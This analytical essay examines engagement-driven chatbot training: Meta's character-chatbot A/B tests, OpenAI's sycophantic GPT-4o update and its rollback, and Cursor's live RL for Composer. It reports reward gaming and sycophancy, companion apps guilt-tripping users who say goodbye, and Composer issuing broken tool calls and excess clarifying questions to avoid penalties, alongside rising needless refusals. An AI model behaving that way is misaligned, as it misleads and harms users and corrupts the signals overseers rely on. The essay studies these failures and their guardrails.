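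Depth can rise without anyone chatting more. Suppose ten users take part in a week-long test, and five of them chat on two days each. Breadth is 10 out of 70 possible user-days, or 14%. If the five active users send 80, 80, 20, 10 and 10 messages, depth is 40. If a new version then drives away the two least active users, depth rises to 60, but breadth falls to 9%. Breadth therefore works as a counter-metric for depth.

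Meta ran a seven-day A/B test for each new version, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The table shows the results against the previous version. A win rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's, so 50% means no difference. Internal traffic comes from contractors and specialists who chat with the characters to test them.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
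|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The team reports that seven of the eight versions improved both metrics, but by these figures only six did. Seven improved breadth and seven improved depth. Both gains were statistically significant in four versions.

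Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 let users ask for images. In a separate comparison with a text-only chatbot, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the version's whole gain. A seven-day test is too short to show whether users will lose interest, and the paper describes no long-term holdout group.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate on user traffic of any version, at 70.7%. But breadth did not change significantly (95% interval −0.40% to +0.48%), and depth fell by 2.9%, which is only just significant. The lack of a gain in breadth is stronger evidence that something went wrong, because version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% with a lower win rate.

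On internal traffic, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model tended to score the previous version higher. The paper is inconsistent about whether these rates came from two reward models trained on different traffic or from one model that scored both kinds of conversation. Either way, the improvement measured on user traffic did not carry over to internal traffic.

The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, which is the overoptimisation researchers had seen in laboratory tests. Meta's reward models did perform poorly on new data. One trained on comparisons up to mid-October matched the annotators' choice in only 56% of November's comparisons from stored conversations and 51% of those from live chats with annotators. After the team added the November data to the model's training, these figures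 rose to 73% and 63%.

A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together instead of scoring each one separately, did not reveal the problem. The chatbot was not trained to raise this model's score, yet the model gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic, the highest of the four versions for which Meta reports this figure. Both types of model learned from the same comparisons, so they may have made the same mistakes.

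The paper also reports a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which the team later corrected, but its detailed results don't show one. The share of replies with an emoji fell from 20.2% in version 10 to 15.9% in version 11, then rose to 16.7% in version 12. The paper gives no figures for later versions. The number of emojis per reply may still have risen. But the 238.5% change the paper reports for emoji use exactly matches the rise in the share of replies that contain lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%, so the team may have confused the two.

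### A ceiling on the win rate

After version 12, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the user and internal rates should be treated as a warning. Like the turning-point limits in the laboratory tests, the 65% limit caps a proxy for the target. The paper describes no training algorithm that enforces the limit, so Meta appears to apply it when evaluating trained models, as in a launch gate.

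The 65% ceiling has little support. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic and brought the two largest gains in breadth, so strict enforcement would have blocked them along with version 12. The paper states that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14's win rate was 68.1%. Elsewhere it gives the limit as 70%, which would have blocked only version 12. Across the other seven versions, higher win rates on user traffic were associated with larger gains in breadth (a correlation of about 0.85), so a low ceiling could block real improvements.

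The warning about disagreement fits the results better than the ceiling does. The user win rate was 27 points above the internal win rate for version 12 and 11 points above it for version 14. For every other version, the two were within 6 points of each other. A limit on this gap set anywhere from 11 to 26 points would have blocked only version 12, whereas a ceiling on the user win rate would have needed to be between 68.1% and 70.7% to do the same. But both rules are based on one clear failure, and the team chose them after seeing it.

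The ceiling also limits only the change from one version to the next. A series of versions with win rates of 60% could end up far from the original model, so the reward model has to be updated with fresh conversations. These help the chatbot's training too. When the team trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's users instead of older prompts, depth was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher.

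### Biases in thumbs-up and continuation signals

The team also trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: give a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The thumbs-up and continuation models mostly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better, but the team judged them unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning for four reasons.

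- Ratings often come too late to credit a useful question.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model learns to reward flattery. Han and colleagues had the same problem with hearts and goodbyes.
- The share of positive reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests.
- The models paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

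The third point matters because a model can look fairly accurate without measuring the quality of any reply. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 10% of replies in romantic role-play and 2% of replies to image requests, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A model that detected only whether a conversation was romantic would rank a reply with a thumbs-up above one without it 68% of the time, counting ties as half. If used in training, it could reward the chatbot for turning ordinary conversations romantic.

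Training on continuation could also teach a chatbot to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that popular companion apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells by trying to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. A continuation model would count these replies as successes.

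Meta used the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help select training examples. Existing models wrote several replies to a prompt, Meta used the scores to rank them, and the chatbot learned to imitate the top-ranked one. This left less room for reward hacking, because the chatbot learned from replies that existing models produced.

A study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash supports this caution. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) combined predictions of 26 user behaviours, such as appreciation and complaints, into one score. They used the score in several ways and measured the results with simulated users. The table shows how many percentage points each result differed from picking replies at random.

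| Use of the score | Predicted retention | Complaints | Users disengaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 64 replies | +3.74 | −0.33 | +0.31 |
| Train the chatbot to imitate the best replies | +0.64 | −0.21 | +1.24 |
| Reinforcement learning | +7.41 | +0.84 | +3.31 |

Reinforcement learning brought the largest gain in predicted retention, but it also increased complaints and disengagement, even though the score was meant to discourage both. The chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Imitation, the method closest to Meta's, did not increase complaints but achieved little.

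### Monitoring style

Meta also looks for superficial habits that the chatbot might learn, such as using emojis, lists, long replies and stock phrases. The team calls these stylistic artefacts, and compares how often each appears in the replies annotators prefer and in those they reject. If 30% of preferred replies and 15% of rejected ones contain "I feel like", a reward model will probably learn to give higher scores to replies containing it. The team makes the same comparison for the replies it selects as training examples, and checks the chatbot's own replies after each stage of training.

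This can reveal a problem before training begins, but only for features someone has thought to count. The team also discards pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis.

A chatbot can develop such habits even when the reward model is unbiased. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in a conversation. Meta now cleans up the conversations it uses in training, and the use of repetitive phrases such as "OMG" has fallen by 60%.

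A training constraint on emojis would work whatever the cause, and it would be easy to apply because a program can quickly count the emojis in every reply.

### What could block a release

Meta tracked many other measures, including needless refusals, preachy tone, poor formatting, replies in the wrong language, and violations of a character's instructions. Instruction violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But the only firm condition for releasing an update is that the model pass automated safety checks and a review by a red team, whose members try to provoke harmful replies. Before the public launch, versions also had to meet thresholds for engagement and for following a character's instructions, but the paper does not specify those thresholds.

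The team usually dealt with other problems in later versions and describes this process as self-correcting, but it can be slow. Needless refusals on internal traffic rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5 and did not return to 17% until version 10. Meta launched the product to the public in the meantime.

Scores on maths and coding tests had no stated margin either. The table compares two versions with the original Llama model.

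| Test | Original model | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP (coding) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

By version 14, the model had recovered almost half of its loss on the harder maths test, even though engagement had kept rising. It had lost a further 11 points on MBPP, while its score on the other coding test had hardly changed. Training for engagement therefore did not damage every skill, and the team mixed some of Llama's original training data into each version to limit such damage. Coding ability may not matter to people who chat with a fictional character, but for a general assistant, a guardrail that allowed drops of up to five points would have blocked version 7 on two of the four tests.

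### Harms that engagement metrics miss

The ceiling on win rates does not protect users if they return more often to a chatbot that is bad for them. The paper mentions no guardrail on dependence, loneliness or time that users would otherwise spend with other people, and no measure of sycophancy. Replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% by version 8, which the paper treats as an improvement, but flattery would also raise this figure. The 19.4% gain in depth could come from better conversations or from people who find it hard to stop, and it is impossible to tell which from the published results.

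*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a harm that engagement metrics would not show. In one of its experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But flattery does not always lengthen a conversation. In the study by Naveed and Fain, people had slightly more exchanges per discussion with the accuracy-first chatbot (3.57) than with the strongly agreeable one (3.28).

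Companies can look for dependence in users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used classifiers to grade conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs of reliance and emotional attachment. In the most severe cases of reliance, users asked whether to shower or eat first, or became distressed about message limits. The study examined each conversation separately, although dependence may develop over many. The classifiers also make mistakes, but Meta could apply one to both groups in an A/B test, and errors that affect both groups equally would largely cancel out.

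Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, has stricter rules for releases. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how the company aims to bring users back the next day but rejects any version that does worse on safety or sycophancy checks. It also automatically reverses a test if the chatbot gets worse at handling crises. In the later study of Ash, a rise in users' distress or complaints would have stopped the live test.

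A guardrail on distress can fail too. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only users' agreement with the chatbot, they got 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from rewarding all 26 behaviours. Signs of distress fell by 2.9 percentage points, so the chatbot would have passed the guardrail. But simulated users also wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. To catch this, a company would also have to track how much users say about their problems.

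## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Unlike Meta, OpenAI has not published results from the training or the A/B test, so outsiders have to rely on its explanations and on what employees have told journalists.

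### A new reward for thumbs-up ratings

ChatGPT's training already combined several scores. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update was also meant to make better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user and of more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not said what that signal measures or how much its influence fell.

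OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial on its own, but together they could still make the model more sycophantic. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on a new reward based on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the new reward has a weight of 0.5, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 1.10 to 1.05. Suppose better memory then lets the chatbot personalise its praise, which raises the flattering reply's rating score to 1.1. The flattering reply now scores higher, by 1.15 to 1.10. Without the new reward, better memory would make no difference. OpenAI itself says only that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

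The main signal worked like a weighted term in the reward. OpenAI could instead have used a training constraint that required the model's average score on that signal to stay at its previous level. This would have helped only if the signal measured sycophancy reasonably well, which OpenAI's explanation suggests but does not establish.

### The checks before launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers created many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

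OpenAI used four main kinds of check at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on stored prompts | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Among the best versions |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
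| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before launch but not measured it.

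OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, so no such test could block the launch. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Having a test might not have been enough, because OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It would also have had to set a margin for how much worse the sycophancy score could get, and block any model that exceeded it.

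Managers therefore had to weigh good scores against the impressions of a few testers, apparently without a rule for cases where the two conflicted. They launched because of the positive response in the A/B test, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

### Complaints and rollback

Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

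It is not obvious why a model that did well in an A/B test provoked such a reaction. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that pleases someone in one reply may annoy them after a week. Or the complaints may have come from a vocal minority while the average user still liked the model. OpenAI could check this by comparing ratings from before and after the launch, but it has not published them.

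The restored version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. A guardrail that compared HH with GG would have detected only HH's additional flattery. An absolute limit, such as sycophancy in no more than 5% of replies to a fixed set of prompts, would have applied to both versions.

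### Three measures that rise together

OpenAI's A/B tests tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. All three can rise when people enjoy being flattered, so none could serve as a counter-metric for the others.

Return visits may be a poor guardrail metric for sycophancy. At Bing, users eventually came back less often when the search results got worse, because they could tell that they had not found what they wanted. But someone who gets encouragement for a bad business plan may not find out for months that the plan is bad, and may return every day in the meantime to discuss it.

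OpenAI also trained its models directly on users' preferences. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, people involved in the training said that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. They also said that staff credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

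Side-by-side comparisons avoid some problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users choose between two answers to the same message, so their choice can't simply reflect their mood or a helpful reply earlier in the conversation. But they may still choose the more flattering answer. OpenAI's A/B tests included side-by-side preferences, so the company was checking its model partly against the same kind of user judgment it had trained the model to satisfy. A good result would show that the training had led users to prefer the model's answers, but not whether those answers were better for them.

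### Do users prefer harmful replies?

Experiments suggest that ratings can rise while advice gets worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied 1,604 people. About half read an account of a dispute in which an online community had judged the narrator in the wrong, then a chatbot's reply that either took the narrator's side or did not. The others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed average answers compared with the non-sycophantic one.

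| Measure | Written dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Willingness to repair the relationship fell as ratings rose, which is how a counter-metric should behave. A company could not measure this willingness from ordinary usage data, but it could survey a small sample of users. Participants were about as likely to call the sycophantic chatbot objective as the non-sycophantic one, so many probably did not notice the flattery and would have had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

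The live experiment probably overstates the effect of flattery compared with balanced advice, because its non-sycophantic chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, even though nobody had established who was at fault. Participants also reported only their intentions, right after the conversation.

Data from real conversations support this. *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic study that looked for signs of dependence on Claude, also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Classifiers flagged conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In ordinary use, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

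When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were still above average if users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average if users had acted on the chatbot's advice or handed over a moral judgment in ways that went against their values. But the classifiers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but they are of little use for detecting false beliefs that users still hold.

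The study was observational, so it could not show how the same people would have rated a different reply. But the pattern held across topics, which makes it less likely to have arisen only because some topics attract both higher ratings and more harmful conversations.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the samples grew. On these prompts, the broader reward model was probably safer than raw ratings would have been, but it did not protect against disempowering replies as a separate guardrail would.

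Heavy use is also poor evidence of benefit. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the finding does not show that use caused the harm. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) announced the results a month before the update, but OpenAI had not yet made its work on emotional reliance part of the release process.

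### Detecting rare harm

The most serious harm from a sycophantic chatbot may affect very few users. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. At the time of the April update, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

OpenAI later began estimating how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share at 0.07% of users active in a given week, or about 560,000 of 800 million. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but an A/B test could show whether a new version made such signs more common.

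Suppose a new version raised the share from 0.07% to 0.08%, which would mean 80,000 more people a week. The usual sample-size rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.0001² ≈ 1.12 million

A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.01 percentage points would need about 865,000 users per group. ChatGPT has enough users for either test, but OpenAI describes its A/B tests as small. A test with 100,000 users per group could reliably detect only a rise to a little over 0.10%. The larger test would also expose 1.12 million people to the new version, and about 110 more of them would show signs of psychosis or mania than with the old one.

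Detection errors make the problem harder. OpenAI compares detecting these cases to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.025% of users have symptoms, and a classifier detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users. If the true share rose by half, to 0.0375%, the flagged share would rise only to 0.08%. The company would need more than a million users per group to detect that increase.

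A one-week test would also miss delusions that develop over weeks or months. The measured share could fall simply because users disclosed less, as in Zhu and colleagues' simulations.

OpenAI therefore also tests models on stored conversations chosen for their difficulty. In one set of more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, its October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of cases. By the sample-size rule, about 470 conversations per version should be enough to detect a fall of five percentage points from that level.

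These scores do not measure how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. The previous version of GPT-5 scored 27% on the same test, but that comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases, which limits how precisely any grader can match expert judgment.

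Sycophancy is much more common than psychosis, so it is easier to measure. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article published by PCWPlus in October 2026, reports that in OpenAI's targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% of GPT-5's. To detect a rise from 14.5% to 20%, a company would need about 660 replies from each version. Such a test could have caught a large increase in flattery before the April launch. It would also give early warning of rarer harms if flattery contributes to them. But a chatbot could become less flattering overall and still encourage delusions in a few users, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots targeted simulated users who were easy to influence.

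### Changes to OpenAI's release process

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early test phase that users could opt into.

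This would have given the testers' doubts about HH much more weight. But the commitment sets no threshold for how much sycophancy, or how many testers' objections, would stop a launch. Managers can still decide that a concern is too vague to outweigh a promising result, as they did in April.

OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback. This could discourage praise that soon becomes tiresome, but a person with a false belief may stay satisfied for a long time with a model that affirms it. In October 2025, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. Emotional reliance includes attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

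GPT-5, released in August 2025, improved on several of these measures. According to OpenAI, it gave undesirable replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. PCWPlus reports that in early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but outside researchers also found progress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by Common Sense Media, a child safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford, in which GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still failed to recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

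### Healthy engagement and the goal of more daily users

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

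Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

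Daily use was also one of the measures on which HH had beaten its rivals. A team under pressure to meet the goal would have a reason to choose warmer, more agreeable versions, even if OpenAI did not intend to bring back sycophancy. The company now had tests that it had lacked in April, but they would have to be strict enough to reject such versions. Concern for engagement had similarly limited how far Facebook would go with changes meant to reduce harm.

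OpenAI could try to make engagement healthier by not counting users who show signs of unhealthy attachment. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Excluding them would therefore hardly affect a goal of 5% growth, and would give teams little reason to prevent attachment. A separate ceiling on the share of such users would protect them better, although OpenAI would have the same trouble measuring small changes as it does with psychosis.

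Pressure to use feedback continued after the April update. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* summarises the Journal's reporting on a December 2025 memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals". Altman also wanted OpenAI's models at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users choose between two models' answers. Tangermann interprets this as a plan to increase engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The phrase could also refer to better filtering of feedback, but aiming for the top of LM Arena would reward the same kind of appeal to users that had misled OpenAI in April. OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

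### Later models

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These models let users choose a friendly tone and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. A friendly tone need not make the chatbot's advice worse. In the written disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether replies sounded friendly or machine-like, and the friendly tone did not change people's judgments about who was right. A company could therefore let users choose the tone while limiting how often the chatbot endorses harmful plans.

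OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to the Journal, officials said in internal meetings that this was partly because the company had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but more than 20,000 people signed petitions over its removal. Their loyalty is another reason not to treat return visits as proof that a model is good for people.

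User preference has also become a check on safety changes. When OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, it found no meaningful difference in users' preferences for everyday replies. The check is reasonable because a safety feature could make ordinary conversations worse. But if users had preferred the old replies, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the feature had made the chatbot less helpful or merely less agreeable.

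OpenAI now announces even small changes in style, as it promised after the April update. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update that made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation.

Recent evidence on whether ChatGPT's behaviour has improved is mixed. In October 2026, PCWPlus reported sycophancy figures for GPT-5, which was by then 14 months old. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although its reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Also in October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

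In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If they also had access to A/B test results, they could check whether versions that users approve of more do worse on sycophancy and emotional reliance.

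## Cursor's coding model, retrained every few hours

Cursor, a tool for writing software, has released retrained models much more often than Meta or OpenAI. Its model, Composer, is a coding agent that reads a project's files, runs commands and edits the code to complete a task the developer describes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how they train Composer on developers' reactions and release a new version as often as every five hours, which is too short a time for any retention test to finish.

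SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The tool is now called Grok Build, Bonifacic reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### A threshold built into Tab's reward

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Wrong suggestions interrupt people, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

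Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so training favours making a suggestion when p is above that threshold and staying silent otherwise. A company can set any threshold t with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

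The threshold applies to every suggestion, so a run of good ones cannot make up for a bad one. The model's estimates also don't have to be right at the start. If Tab overestimates p, users reject more suggestions than expected, and training makes similar suggestions less likely. This correction works because users accept or reject each suggestion almost immediately.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab mostly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected.

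Acceptance is still an imperfect target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. Cursor's full reward accounts for a suggestion's size, which may reduce the same problem.

### The five-hour loop

Each round of Composer's live training has four steps:

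1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from developers' sessions with the current version, and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.
3. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from its own engineers' work.
4. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

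The third step is a launch gate. Cursor uses live training only to improve a model that is already good, because developers would abandon a poor one and stop providing feedback. Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding projects. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company supplies some of the computing infrastructure, explains that in simulation the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the results can be compared. With a real developer's request, it gets one attempt, so the signal is noisier, and a bad result affects the developer's work.

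In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals, test length or number of users. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so their improvement shows that training improved what it targeted but doesn't rule out harm elsewhere.

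### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by issuing tool calls, such as instructions to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which seems reasonable because such a call reveals little about coding. But Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

This can happen even though a discarded example has no direct effect on training. Suppose that on a hard task, Composer issues a valid call 98% of the time and a broken one 2% of the time. Valid attempts usually fail, and each failure makes them less likely, while nothing makes broken calls less likely. If penalties halve the probability of a valid call to 49%, the probability of a broken one rises to 51%, even though training never rewarded broken calls.

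Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. The size of the penalty matters. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%, attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.6, so a broken call with a penalty of only 0.5 would still be the better choice.

Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem. The share of discarded examples would have been a natural counter-metric, because it should stay roughly constant if broken calls are accidents.

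### Too many clarifying questions

Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It therefore learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply.

Cursor has not described the quirk, but a reward that scores each edit against the average edit would have this effect. Suppose developers make four equally common kinds of request, and keep Composer's edits 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The average is 75%, so edits of the last two kinds score below zero, and Composer does better by asking a question. The average for the remaining edits is then 85%, so edits of the second kind score below zero too. Composer ends up editing for only a quarter of requests. If the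 reward had used a fixed threshold, as Tab's does, and set it at 65%, Composer would have stopped editing only for the last kind.

In this example, the share of edits that users keep rises from 75% to 90%, while the number of kept edits per 100 requests falls from 75 to about 23. Latency might also fall, because a question takes less time than an edit. Two of the three measures in Cursor's A/B results could therefore have improved because the model asked questions instead of making edits. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against that explanation, but the number of kept edits per request would show whether it is correct.

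Cursor noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it. The editing rate served as a counter-metric, but the team learned that it needed one only after the rate had fallen. A minimum editing rate would be risky as a training constraint, since Composer could meet it by changing code when a developer had only asked a question. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that call for no edit. Using both as launch gates could limit both missed edits and unwanted ones.

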